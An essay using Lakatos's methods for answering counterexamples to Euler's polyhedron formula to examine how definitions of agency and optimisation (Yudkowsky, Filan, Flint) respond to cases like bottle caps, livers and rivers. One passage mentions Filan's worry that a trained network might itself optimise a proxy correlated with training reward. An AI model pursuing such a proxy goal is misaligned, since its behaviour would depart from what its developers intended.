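# Monster-barring, exception-barring and concept-stretching: how definitions of agency answer counterexamples

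## How mathematicians answered counterexamples to Euler's polyhedron formula

In philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence research, an agent is broadly something that acts in pursuit of goals. A person is an agent and a stone is not, but people disagree about many things in between. Attempts to define agency exactly keep running into awkward cases. One definition includes a thermostat or a bottle cap, and another excludes human beings. This difficulty is familiar in agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *We are confused about agency*, an essay on the field's culture, takes its title from a common refrain in the field.

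A counterexample to a definition is a case that the definition includes but should exclude (over-inclusion), or excludes but should include (under-inclusion). The person who proposed the definition can respond by dropping it or by changing something to keep it. A change made to keep the definition is a rescue. Some rescues are refinements, which leave us knowing more about the thing defined. Others are mere intuition-fitting, in which the proposer adds clauses only to match the verdicts people already held about the known cases. The two can look exactly alike on paper because both make the definition longer.

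In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) sorted the ways mathematicians have rescued claims from counterexamples into a handful of methods, drawing on a century and a half of argument over Euler's polyhedron formula. The work appeared in four journal instalments in 1963 and 1964, and in an enlarged version as a posthumous book in 1976. It is a dialogue between a teacher and pupils in an imaginary classroom. The dialogue tidies the history, and the footnotes record what happened. They often show that a distinguished mathematician had published a pupil's seemingly absurd remark.

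### The conjecture and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces and straight edges. A cube has 8 vertices (corners), 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces, gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that the same sum comes out for every ordinary solid one tries: with V vertices, E edges and F faces,

V − E + F = 2.

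Euler was looking for a way to classify solids. Flat figures can be classified by their number of sides, which always equals their number of corners, but the number of faces does not settle what kind of solid something is. Descartes had nearly reached the formula a century earlier. He stated that a solid has 2F + 2V − 4 plane angles, and that it has twice as many plane angles as edges. Setting 2F + 2V − 4 equal to 2E and halving gives Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2. Descartes never took this step because he was still thinking in terms of angles and faces. Euler introduced the concept of an edge. Solids that satisfy the formula have since been called "Eulerian".

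The Teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. We imagine the polyhedron as hollow, with a surface of thin rubber, then cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Edges may bend, but only one face has gone, so V − E + F = 2 for the solid exactly if V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. (The cube now gives 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.) Next, we draw diagonals across the faces of the network until all of them are triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum doesn't change; the cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1. Then we remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, and in both cases the sum is unchanged. The last remaining triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the sum is 1 for the network and therefore 2 for the solid.

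Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought this proof settled the matter. But the pupils ask how anyone knows that every polyhedron will flatten, that every new diagonal will make a new face, and that the triangles will always come off in one of the two ways described. The Teacher cheerfully admits to not knowing. The Teacher sees a proof as a thought-experiment that breaks a conjecture into lemmas, or subordinate claims, and thinks it is useful because it gives critics more claims to challenge. The proof above yields a flattening lemma, a triangulating lemma and a removal lemma.

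Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between local counterexamples, which refute a lemma, and global counterexamples, which refute the conjecture itself. The pupil Gamma produces one that is local but not global by removing a triangle from the middle of the cube's network. This removes one face but no edges or vertices, so the removal lemma is false, although the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. The Teacher restricts the lemma to triangles on the boundary. Gamma then chooses an order of removing boundary triangles in which one removal takes away two edges and no vertex, splitting the network in two. The Teacher could claim to have meant all along a triangle whose removal does not disconnect the network, but declines because that would be dishonest. Instead, the Teacher weakens the lemma to say only that some suitable order of removal exists, which H. Reichardt proved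 in 1941.

### The counterexamples

Local counterexamples call for repairs to the proof. The global ones are more serious, and the nineteenth century produced a fair number of them.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested cubes: a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Twin tetrahedra sharing one edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Twin tetrahedra sharing one vertex | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
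| Kepler's "urchin", with 12 star-shaped faces | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Crested cube: a small cube on the top face of a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

Simon Lhuilier published the nested cubes, the picture frame and the crested cube in 1812–13. He got the idea for the nested cubes from a friend's mineral collection, in which some clear crystals had an opaque crystal inside. Hessel, who had also been looking at crystals, added the twin tetrahedra twenty years later. Each face of the urchin is a five-pointed star whose edges pass through one another. Johannes Kepler described it in 1619, and Louis Poinsot, who rediscovered it, pointed out in 1809 that it breaks the formula. The cylinder has two circular edges, no vertices, and three faces if one counts the curved jacket. The class never quite settles whether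 anyone should take it seriously.

### Surrender and monster-barring

When the nested cubes appear, Gamma advises the class to give up. Gamma argues that one counterexample refutes a conjecture as thoroughly as ten would, so the class should scrap both the conjecture and the proof and try something new. Lakatos calls this the method of surrender. The Teacher agrees that the conjecture is false as it stands but keeps the proof, because a failed attempt can still lead to a discovery, as when Columbus failed to reach India. Surrender is logically sound, but it disregards the fact that the formula holds for an enormous range of solids, which something must explain.

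The pupil Delta, by contrast, argues that the theorem has a proof, so the fault must lie with the alleged counterexample. Delta calls the pair of nested cubes a monster, not a polyhedron. Gamma objects that the cubes fit the definition of a polyhedron as a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces, which is roughly the definition in Adrien-Marie Legendre's 1794 textbook. Delta replies that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the nested cubes are two polyhedra, one inside the other. Delta adds that a pregnant woman is likewise no counterexample to the thesis that human beings have one head.

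Delta continues monster-barring, amending a definition to exclude each counterexample. Twin tetrahedra form a single connected surface, so Delta now requires that exactly two polygons meet at every edge, which excludes the twins that share an edge (four polygons meet there), and that one can travel from any face to any other without passing through a vertex, which excludes the twins that touch at a point. August Möbius introduced this definition in 1865 for this purpose, and modern textbooks repeat it without mentioning what it was meant to exclude. The urchin still satisfies it, so Delta amends the definition of a polygon to say that its edges may have no points in common except the vertices. Gamma objects that the amendment has nothing to do with being a polygon, since lifting an edge of the star slightly off the page removes the crossing. The picture frame also passes, so Delta observes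 that any plane through a point in its hole cuts it in two separate polygons, and requires that through every point in space there be at least one plane that cuts a true polyhedron in a single polygon. Finally, the cylinder passes all of these tests, and Delta adds that an edge must have two vertices.

Early in this sequence the pupil Alpha loses patience and suggests that Delta simply define a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. This would end the dispute and any need to investigate further. Another pupil calls this definition "Def. P", for Perfect Definition. Def. P makes the formula true of all polyhedra but uninformative, because nobody can call a solid a polyhedron without first having counted its vertices, edges and faces. Alpha is joking, but Ludwig Schläfli rejected the urchin in 1852 explicitly because the formula fails for it, and Richard Baltzer suggested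 in the 1860s that solids that break the formula are not genuine polyhedra and should go by another name.

The Teacher objects that monster-barring always works. A sufficiently deft redefinition of "polyhedron", "polygon" or "edge" will dispose of any counterexample, so its success is no evidence that it was a good idea. A redefinition can also exclude solids that satisfy Euler's formula. Ernest de Jonquières devised the clause about cutting planes around 1890 to exclude the picture frame, but Lakatos remarks in a footnote that it also excludes some dented solids for which the formula holds, which de Jonquières may not have noticed. The clause excluded them because it was designed to fit one counterexample and had nothing to do with why the formula holds.

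Monster-barrers such as Delta had a respectable motive. Some writers at the time said that Euler's theorem was generally valid but had exceptions, as if a universal statement could be true and still have counterexamples. The pupil Eta admits taking up monster-barring in revolt against this view. A sound proof and real exceptions are incompatible, and Eta thought it more reasonable to doubt the exceptions.

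### Exception-barring and monster-adjustment

The pupil Beta accepts the awkward solids as genuine polyhedra but holds that the formula is true in a domain that excludes them. Beta therefore restates the conjecture to cover all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. Beta claims to be certain of this version but, when asked about the twin tetrahedra, apologises and adds a clause against "multiple structure". This is piecemeal exception-barring. Lhuilier and his editor Joseph Gergonne made the same mistake historically, believing that Lhuilier's list of exceptions was complete when it omitted the twin tetrahedra. The class later finds that the crested cube is a counterexample to Beta's amended version, since it has no cavity, tunnel or multiple structure.

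Beta then retreats further in a single step, restricting the formula to convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. This leaves out many dented solids that satisfy the formula, and Beta's only reason for excluding them is caution. Pushing in one corner of a cube a little, for example, does not change the counts. The smaller domain may not be safe either (Gamma mentions that the cylinder is convex, and Beta calls this a joke). The Teacher's deeper objection to both versions is that Beta chose the restriction by looking at the exceptions, without consulting the proof. Convexity may well be enough to make every lemma true, but nothing in Cauchy's argument singles it out, so the restricted theorem does not explain why convex solids satisfy the formula.

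Still, exception-barring is more candid than monster-barring. Beta states the restriction in the claim itself, whereas Delta keeps the wording "all polyhedra are Eulerian" and narrows the meaning of "polyhedra" with each amendment, so the change doesn't show in the sentence.

Rho, another pupil, keeps both the definition and the domain unchanged and maintains that the urchin is an ordinary Eulerian polyhedron whose parts others have miscounted. Rho counts the points of its 12 stars as separate triangles, which gives 60 faces, 90 edges and 32 vertices, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Monsters do not exist, Rho says, "only monstrous interpretations". The same treatment works on the crested cube. Its top face is a square ring, with the small cube rising from the middle, and Rho declares that hidden edges run across the ring from the corners of the small cube to those of the large one. These four edges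 divide the ring into four faces, so the sum becomes 16 − 28 + 14 = 2.

This is monster-adjustment, and both de Jonquières and Ludwig Matthiessen practised it. Matthiessen thought he could find hidden edges and faces in every exception, including polyhedra with tunnels and cavities. De Jonquières barred those as monsters but adjusted the star-shaped solids and the crested cube, using whichever method was convenient. Poinsot showed in 1809 that the urchin breaks the formula, but in 1858 he stated that the formula holds for all polyhedra, including star-shaped ones, because he had come to see their faces as triangles.

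Alpha answers Rho by granting that both descriptions of the urchin are legitimate. The urchin is an example of the theorem under one description and a counterexample under the other, and the only reason Rho gives for preferring the first is that it agrees with the theorem. This objection does not rule out every redescription, since Rho's might have been a discovery if there were an independent reason to count the triangles as faces. But Rho has no such reason, and Kepler, who valued the urchin as a regular solid made of twelve equal stars, had at least as good a reason to count the stars instead.

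### Lemma-incorporation

The Teacher accepts the picture frame as a genuine counterexample and looks for where the proof fails. The first step fails because the frame will not stretch flat after a face is removed, since it would inflate into a ring rather than a ball, as a cube would. The Teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if it can be stretched flat after a face is removed, and restates the theorem for simple polyhedra. This turns the refuted lemma into a condition of the theorem. Nested cubes, twin tetrahedra and the urchin also fail the condition, though nobody framed it with them in mind.

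The next counterexample is the crested cube, which is simple but still has V − E + F = 3, so another claim in the proof must be false. Beta traces the failure to the ring-shaped face. A diagonal from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge leaves the ring in one piece, so it adds an edge without adding a face. Beta expects the Teacher to restrict the theorem to polyhedra with triangular faces, which would exclude the ordinary cube as well as the crested one. The Teacher instead identifies the exact claim that failed, that a diagonal cuts any face in two, and calls the faces for which it holds simply-connected. The theorem is now that V − E + F = 2 for any simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply-connected.

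Downing's commentary on the dialogue, *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, restates the procedure without geometry. Someone claims that a relation R holds in all cases and supports this with an argument, but then a case turns up in which R fails. One finds the step of the argument that fails in the same case, checks that it does not break down into smaller steps of which only one is at fault, and then restricts the claim to the cases in which that step holds. This check separates the Teacher's condition from Beta's triangles.

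An exception-barrer and a lemma-incorporator may end up with sentences of the same form, "all polyhedra of such and such a sort are Eulerian". But Beta derived the restriction from the exceptions, while the Teacher derived it from the argument, so the Teacher's restriction also identifies which properties of a solid make the formula true of it.

The cylinder is a problem for lemma-incorporation. It counts as simple, because one can remove its base and stretch the rest flat. It also meets the condition that every diagonal of a face cuts the face in two, but only because a circle has no corners and therefore no diagonals. The cylinder thus appears to meet both conditions while giving a sum of 1. Alpha, who has so far opposed monster-barring, protests that everyone had understood a face to have at least one diagonal, and the class points out that this is Delta's monster-barring applied to lemmas.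 Gamma proposes stating the additional condition openly and would accept any condition that the cylinder fails. The pupil Lambda replies that one might then as well add the lemma that all polyhedra have at least 17 edges, which would exclude the cylinder but also the cube. Lambda's point is that a new condition must belong to the argument. If it need only exclude the latest counterexample, lemma-incorporation is just a more open form of monster-barring.

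Omega worries about something else. Every condition added to the theorem makes it safer and narrower, and a theorem could become perfectly safe by covering almost nothing. The pupil Zeta shows how to go in the other direction. Take two Eulerian solids, whose sums add up to 4, and glue them together along one matching face. The vertices and edges around the join cancel out, two faces vanish, and the sum is 2 again. Now glue two suitably shaped solids along two separate faces. Four faces vanish and the sum is 0, and the result has a hole through it: it is the picture frame. Carrying on in this way, a body made by double-gluing n such solids in succession has

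V − E + F = 2 − 2(n − 1).

Erasing an edge without merging two faces creates a ring-shaped face and raises the sum by 1. The crested cube therefore has 2 + 1 = 3. A frame whose front and back are plain rings, with no mitred joints, should have 0 + 2 = 2, and the count confirms this (16 − 24 + 10 = 2), so the frame satisfies Euler's formula despite having two separate defects. Zeta's theorem predicts how far the former monsters depart from the formula, which barring or adjusting could not do. The pupils then extend the formula to cavities and other oddities until Gamma complains of a flood of pretentious trivialities, and they don't agree on where such extensions stop being worthwhile.

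### Who changed the meaning of "polyhedron"?

Late in the dialogue, the pupil Pi defends Delta, who has until then seemed to keep narrowing the concept of a polyhedron to protect the theorem. Pi argues that Delta kept the old concept while everyone else changed it. When Euler proposed the conjecture, according to Pi, people understood polyhedra to be the convex solids and a few mildly dented ones. The formula was true of these, and the proof was flawless. The refuters then stretched the word to cover frames and hollow cubes, which its first users had never had in mind, and announced that the formula was false. Delta's misfortune was Legendre's definition, "a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces", which covered far more than Legendre intended. If the original definition had fitted the original idea, the refuters would have had to add one laborious clause after another to include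 their monsters.

Lakatos concedes in a footnote that this is false as history. Kepler had described the urchin more than a century before Euler wrote, even if geometers later forgot about it. Lakatos adds that Pi is right in a "rational" history, of which actual history is frequently a caricature. The reconstruction has had its critics, but the joke reflects a real difficulty. We can't say whether Delta contracted the concept or the others expanded it without knowing what the concept was beforehand, and the written definition covered different solids from the ones people pictured.

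The class had already distinguished two sorts of counterexample. A logical counterexample shows that a theorem is false, while a heuristic one shows only that it is poor. For example, once the theorem is restricted to simple polyhedra, the picture frame no longer contradicts it, but the theorem doesn't help explain frames. Pi now claims that the supposedly logical counterexamples were heuristic too. In the language of Euler's day, "all polyhedra are Eulerian" and "the picture frame is not Eulerian" were consistent, because a frame did not count as a polyhedron. The two statements conflict only if people agree to widen the meaning of "polyhedron". Anyone who presents such a counterexample is in effect proposing a change of language, which others may decline.

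Accepting the counterexamples helps mathematicians notice what a proof assumes. A mathematician with the narrow concept who discovered Cauchy's proof would think only of solids that flatten nicely and have faces that a diagonal cuts in two, so it would never occur to them that these are conditions. The proof would seem certain only because they couldn't imagine a solid that failed to meet them. Mathematicians needed the frame and the crested cube to see that the argument relied on these conditions.

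Concept-stretching has no natural limit. The sceptical pupil Kappa points out that any statement is true if one reads its terms narrowly enough and false if one reads them widely enough. He offers to refute 2 + 2 = 4 by packing two two-pound articles in a box that weighs one pound, which makes five pounds in total. Another pupil, Theta, answers that one must distinguish stretching that helps knowledge grow from stretching that merely destroys. This is surely correct, but the dialogue ends without a rule for making the distinction.

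Pi's reversal also means that the proof replaces the old concept rather than narrowing it. Nobody in 1750 would have called a globe with a political map on it a polyhedron, but Cauchy's proof works for one, with countries as faces and borders as edges, provided that no country forms a ring around another (as Italy does around San Marino). The condition "simple, with simply-connected faces" therefore keeps only what the proof uses, and drops the requirement that faces be flat and edges straight. Lakatos calls such a concept proof-generated, and different proofs generate different concepts. Gergonne's proof applies to any solid with a face through which one could photograph the whole interior, and Legendre's to any solid that one can project from an inner point on to a surrounding sphere without overlaps. What mathematicians called several proofs of Euler's theorem were therefore proofs of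 several theorems with a common origin.

The idea extends beyond polyhedra. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) describes a proof-generated definition as one that mathematicians need to prove a particular conjecture they consider valuable. It gives as a further example Carathéodory's definition of the measurable sets, those to which one can consistently assign a size. The conjecture's value justifies the definition, whether or not the definition matches what anyone previously meant by the word. Pi would say that it usually does not, just as a zoologist's definition of "fish" does not match that of a sailor who counts whales as fish.

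### From a theorem to a definition of agency

All of these pupils are defending or attacking the theorem "All polyhedra are Eulerian". They disagree about what counts as a polyhedron but agree about which solids are Eulerian, since anyone can count corners, edges and faces. They can also go back to the theorem's proof. Often, no theorem follows from a definition of agency, and nobody uses the definition as a premise. It can then be checked only against people's judgements about cases.

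Objections to work on agency therefore come in two kinds, which are easy to confuse. Suppose someone defines an agent as a system that reaches the same end state from many different starting states. A critic might reply that a river fits this definition, since it reaches the sea from wherever rain falls in its basin, but is not an agent. This is an objection to what the definition counts as an agent. Suppose the author then claims that agents, so defined, get round obstacles, and the critic points to a river blocked by a dam. This is an objection to a claim about agents. It doesn't depend on whether a river is "really" an agent, because the river fits the author's definition and has failed to get round the dam.

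The roles are also reversed. Both sides agreed that the formula fails for the urchin, but the formula's defender called the urchin a monster and denied that it was a polyhedron. With the river, the critic is the one who rejects the example, insisting that such a thing cannot be an agent even though both sides agree it meets the definition. The definition's author may simply accept the river as an agent, which would stretch the concept as the refuters stretched "polyhedron". Pi's question about who is keeping the old concept and who is stretching it has an even less certain answer here, because the first users of the word "agent" left no agreed list of agents.

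Allowing for these differences, the methods carry over fairly well. Surrender means dropping the definition because of the river, and perhaps replacing it with another. A monster-barrer says that "system" always meant something with its own source of energy, and will claim a further unstated meaning when the next awkward case appears. An exception-barrer admits that the river meets the conditions and restricts the definition to, for example, animals and machines, or more cautiously to adult human beings, which excludes the dog as well as the river. The line between barring monsters and barring exceptions is thinner for a definition than it was for the theorem, because restricting a definition's domain changes the definition. The remaining difference is whether the author admits the change. Monster-adjustment keeps the wording and redescribes the case, perhaps by saying that the river has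 no end state because the water evaporates and returns as rain. As with the urchin, one should ask whether there was any reason to describe the case that way before it threatened the definition.

Unlike the other methods, lemma-incorporation does not carry over by itself, because it needs an argument to inspect and the bare definition supplies none. The claim about obstacles does rest on an argument, which is that being knocked off course puts the system into a new starting state, and the system reaches the same end from its various starting states. The dam shows that the first step is wrong, because a dam changes the ground over which the water has to flow instead of moving the water to a new starting state. If that step is made a condition, the claim becomes that agents of this kind recover from obstacles that only displace them, within the range of starting states the definition covers.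 The river does recover from those. The failure has produced a distinction between withstanding displacement and withstanding a change in the surroundings, which was not in the original definition and can be applied to systems that nobody has yet argued about.

Some definitions are not meant to capture a shared concept. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, stipulates that "agency" means a kind of process and "agent" means a system with a certain internal architecture. The river is no objection to such a stipulation, because authors may use words as they please. The only fair questions are whether the stipulated notion is useful and whether the author later slips back into the ordinary sense of the word. The same holds for a proof-generated definition, except that the theorem that needs it already shows its use.

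There is a Def. P for agency too. Someone with a favourite mathematical description of agents can define an agent as whatever satisfies it. Rivers and people then count as agents only to the extent that they satisfy the description, so no case can count against the definition. It could still be useful if something else followed from it, as the sum for the picture frame follows from Zeta's gluing. If nothing else follows, the definition makes the description true of all agents but gives no further reason to study them, just as Alpha's joke would have made Euler's formula true of all polyhedra without giving geometers further reason to study the solids.

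## The bottle cap and the liver: defining an optimiser

Many attempts to define agency begin with optimisation because it looks easier to define. An optimiser is, roughly, something that pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. This description does not mention beliefs or intentions, and it seems to make optimisation measurable, since we can ask how unlikely the outcome would have been without the push.

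### Counting bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed such a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a space of possible outcomes and a ranking of them by preference. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that came about, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

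optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as preferred as the actual one ÷ all outcomes).

Suppose a process brings about the single best of 1,024 possible outcomes. The share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved is 1/1,024, so the process has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. If 256 of the outcomes were at least as good, the share would be a quarter and the power only 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share, and 20 bits corresponds to about one outcome in a million. When some outcomes are more likely than others, we weight each by its probability without any optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, assumes a default distribution of this kind, which can be read as what we expect if we do nothing or if we take some default action. The two readings can give different numbers of bits for the same outcome.

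The ranking causes more trouble than the baseline. If we toss a coin 30 times and get a random-looking sequence, some ranking puts exactly that sequence at the top, and by that ranking the coin has exerted 30 bits of optimisation. In a comment on *Optimization* (2008), a slightly earlier essay by Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that we can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something unless we limit the preferences we consider. Yudkowsky therefore adds two conditions. Saying what a system wants, and how good it is at getting it, must shorten the total description of what the system does. There must also be no better description that doesn't mention optimisation. The chess computer Deep Blue meets both conditions for most of us, because it is much easier to predict that it will win than to predict its moves. A coin that always lands heads fails the second, because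 we learn nothing more from "it wants to land heads" than from "it always lands heads".

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the second condition depends on the observer. A mind powerful enough to model our brains like the moving parts of a machine would not need to describe us as wanting anything.

A high score is also not always evidence that an optimiser was at work. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would exert at least 100 bits. As a commenter on the essay noticed, an outcome worth 10 bits then counts against there having been one, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The score measures only how rare an outcome is, so we also need to know something about the possible causes before we can say what produced it.

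### A cap, a liver and a Go player

Measuring an outcome in bits doesn't identify the object responsible for it. An obvious test is to imagine the object gone. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan describes the resulting type of definition, under which a system is optimising for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system did not exist or were randomly scrambled. He had been attacking such definitions since 2018, and he counted Yudkowsky's among them.

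Filan wanted a definition that people could check against a program's source code before running it. He was concerned that someone training a neural network to control a machine might unknowingly produce one that itself optimises for a quantity that happened to correlate with reward during training. Such a network could steer towards strange results in use.

Filan's first counterexample, which he owes largely to the researcher Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. The cap keeps in water that would otherwise sooner or later evaporate or spill. The goal "water in the bottle" is achieved much better than it would be if the cap were missing or had a hole in it, so the cap is an optimiser under the definition. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong, because the cap is a rigid object and the optimiser was whoever designed it.

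Filan concedes at once that the cap is not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's full definition. "A rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply than any account of what it is trying to do, so the clause about better descriptions already excludes it. This is probably not monster-barring, because Yudkowsky wrote the clause ten years before Filan published the example. He wrote it to deal with coins and made-up preferences, and it excludes the cap as a by-product, much as the Teacher's condition of simplicity excluded the urchin.

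Filan objects that the clause excludes too much. He thinks a program that pursues a goal clumsily, in ways that anyone with the source code can predict, should still count as an optimiser. Under the clause, it would stop being one as soon as somebody understood it. One comment on Yudkowsky's essay accepts a similar consequence, saying that playing draughts takes no optimisation power now that a program can play it provably correctly. Filan, by contrast, says that he can understand a standard algorithm for choosing among uncertain options right down to the physics, and that it still seems to him to be an optimisation algorithm.

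Filan uses the liver to try to give a case the clause won't exclude, because a liver is complicated and hard to describe mechanically. If his liver vanished or behaved very differently, he couldn't earn money and his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do to raise the balance much further. By the definition, his liver is therefore an excellent optimiser of his bank balance. Filan thinks it more correct to say that the liver clears toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion, though he considers this a less precise account of its behaviour.

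The liver may not get past the clause. As one commenter pointed out, describing the liver in terms of health compresses what it does better than describing it in terms of money. A defender of Yudkowsky could say that his conditions, applied properly, select the right goal. The liver is still a clear counterexample to the comparison with absence alone, which can't distinguish between the two goals if the liver's disappearance would harm both.

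Another commenter noted that the cap and the liver are both products of powerful optimisers, namely human designers and evolution. The commenter suggested that the test may be sound but misread, and that a system which passes is *downstream* of an optimiser for the goal in question. This keeps the test but no longer uses it to define an optimiser. Filan replied that natural selection, or the earth's crust, would then be downstream of an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without either. His liver would likewise be downstream of an optimiser for his income.

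The commenter answered that the system must also come causally after the optimiser, and expected further conditions to turn up. This is Beta's piecemeal exception-barring. The new condition rules out the earth's crust, which formed before anyone wanted hotels. It is less effective against the liver, which comes after evolution, and Filan himself describes evolution as having something to do with his income.

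The cap and the liver are both cases of over-inclusion. In 2024 Filan added a case of under-inclusion, borrowed from the philosophy of moral responsibility. In a Frankfurt case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does, unaware that a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him anyway. She seems responsible although she could not have done otherwise. In Filan's version, he is playing Go, thinking through the consequences of various moves and choosing the ones most likely to win. Unknown to him, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Without Filan, his side would be more likely to win, so by the definition he is not optimising to win and might even be optimising to lose.

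Someone replying to the post argues that if Filan's goal is really for his side to win, failing to hand over to Shin is a flaw in his play, and if it isn't, he may be optimising very well for something else, such as winning by himself. This is monster-adjustment, and the respondent recognises the danger that anybody could be described as optimising perfectly for exactly what they do. He proposes allowing only simple goals, but admits that this doesn't deal with a player who is mistaken about his situation. Filan's player doesn't know that Shin is there, and would choose the same moves in an empty room, where the definition would count him as an optimiser.

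The mistake in all of these cases is to judge whether something steers towards a goal by whether it makes a difference to that goal. The cap keeps the water in but does nothing different when the water level changes. The Go player responds to every move on the board, and his presence makes no favourable difference only because of who is standing behind him. Adding a clause about simple descriptions or causal history doesn't correct the mistake.

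### Flint's optimising systems

One comment on Filan's original example suggested a different test, using a superintelligent bottle cap that has manufacturing arms and is dedicated to staying on its bottle. Both this cap and an ordinary one stay on during normal handling, but only the superintelligent one would stay on while people did their best to remove it. On this view, an optimiser gets its result in a much wider range of circumstances than an ordinary object does, including when people try to prevent it.

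Alex Flint made this kind of robustness central to a definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020). An optimising system is a physical system that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller set of *target configurations*, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way. The definition applies to the whole system, without dividing it into a part that optimises and a part that gets optimised.

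Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x, computes the slope of (x² − 2)², which is 4x(x² − 2), and repeatedly moves the guess downhill by a thousandth of the slope. From a guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, it still returns to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. At this step size, a starting guess of −1 leads to the negative root, 0 leaves the program stuck, and 100 sends the guesses off towards infinity, so Flint overstates when he says that any starting number will do. The basin runs from just above 0 to a little over 15, which fits his remark that every basin has an edge.

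The same description covers a team of builders sealed in a chamber with materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning. A tree also qualifies, since it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. Billiard balls do not, because moving one mid-shot changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, since it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

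Flint gives two reasons for excluding the bottle cap. The first is that the configurations with the water inside the bottle make up both the basin and the target, so the target is no smaller than the basin. The second is that if someone removes a molecule of water from the bottle, nothing brings it back. Flint regards the second reason as a restatement of the first, but one critic's objection defeats only the first. The critic pointed out that Flint chose the basin himself and could have included configurations with water outside the bottle, which would make the target smaller than the basin. The second reason would still hold, because water outside a bottle with an ordinary cap doesn't go back in. If a special cap let molecules in but not out, the water would go back in, and the capped bottle would be an optimising system. Whether the definition excludes a capped bottle therefore depends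 on how the system behaves. The ordinary cap fails the same requirement as the satellite, so excluding it is not monster-barring.

Flint handles the liver differently. He counts a person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, as an optimising system, because people overcome many obstacles to earning. The liver is a necessary part of that system, but Flint holds that the question of whether it is the part doing the optimising has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. He recommends dropping the concept of an optimiser and asking only about whole systems. In Lakatos's terms, he surrenders the original concept and offers another.

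This misses what Filan was asking. Filan answered that a liver clearly *is* an optimiser, since it performs its tasks reliably and keeps conditions in the body stable. He had only denied that it optimises his income. Flint could have replied using his own method, which is to disturb the supposed target and see what responds. If a thief empties Filan's bank account, Filan will probably work harder, while his liver carries on as before. If the level of some toxin in his blood rises, his liver responds. So the question of whether the liver optimises Filan's income has a sensible answer, and Flint need not have dismissed it.

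Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley satisfies the definition. He treats optimisation as a matter of degree. The ball recovers from a push but not from a barrier across the slope, whereas a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom would get over the barrier too. This is open concept-stretching, but it lets Flint compare systems by how many kinds of disturbance they withstand and by whether a tiny change would give them a new target. Altering a few memory cells will redirect the robot, but no tiny change will redirect the ball, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all of its cells. These distinctions apply to systems outside the dispute over bottle caps. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, also accepts systems with attractors as optimisers and reserves the word "agent" for the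 more interesting ones.

The universe is a harder case because it moves towards maximum disorder from wherever it starts, as an optimiser with an enormous basin and a definite target would. But almost every possible configuration of matter is already close to maximum disorder, so the target fills nearly the whole basin. Flint concludes that the universe doesn't qualify, or is at most an "extremely weak optimizing system". Yudkowsky's formula gives a similar result, since a target that takes up 99 per cent of the space is worth about 0.015 bits. The critic who questioned the basin of the bottle objected that a system which gets nearly everything into its target should count as a strong optimiser, but this confuses how reliably a system hits its target with how hard the target is to hit.

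Another reader objected that water lying in a bottle cap could evaporate, so the cap would end up dry from a wide range of starting states and Flint's definition would count it as an optimising system. The reader added that Flint could not exclude the cap on the grounds that evaporation increases disorder, since people and robots increase disorder too. Flint replied that his example was a cap *on* a bottle, which does not put escaped water back. He agreed that a container built to evaporate water and condense it in one central place would qualify, in the same way as the ball. The objection therefore fails against the original case, but it shows that the definition applies only to an object together with its surroundings, a set of starting points and a target. With enough freedom in choosing these, one can find an optimising system almost anywhere, even in a metal bar that evens out its own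 temperature.

The choice of configuration space matters most when measuring an optimiser's strength. One reader described a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. If the variable can take 1,024 values, setting it to zero counts as 10 bits of optimisation, and if it occupies 64 bits of memory, it counts as 64. The programmer can therefore make the program as powerful an optimiser as they like by giving it more memory to clear. Flint's definition includes no rule for choosing the configuration space, and the reader doubted that any rule would make all observers agree.

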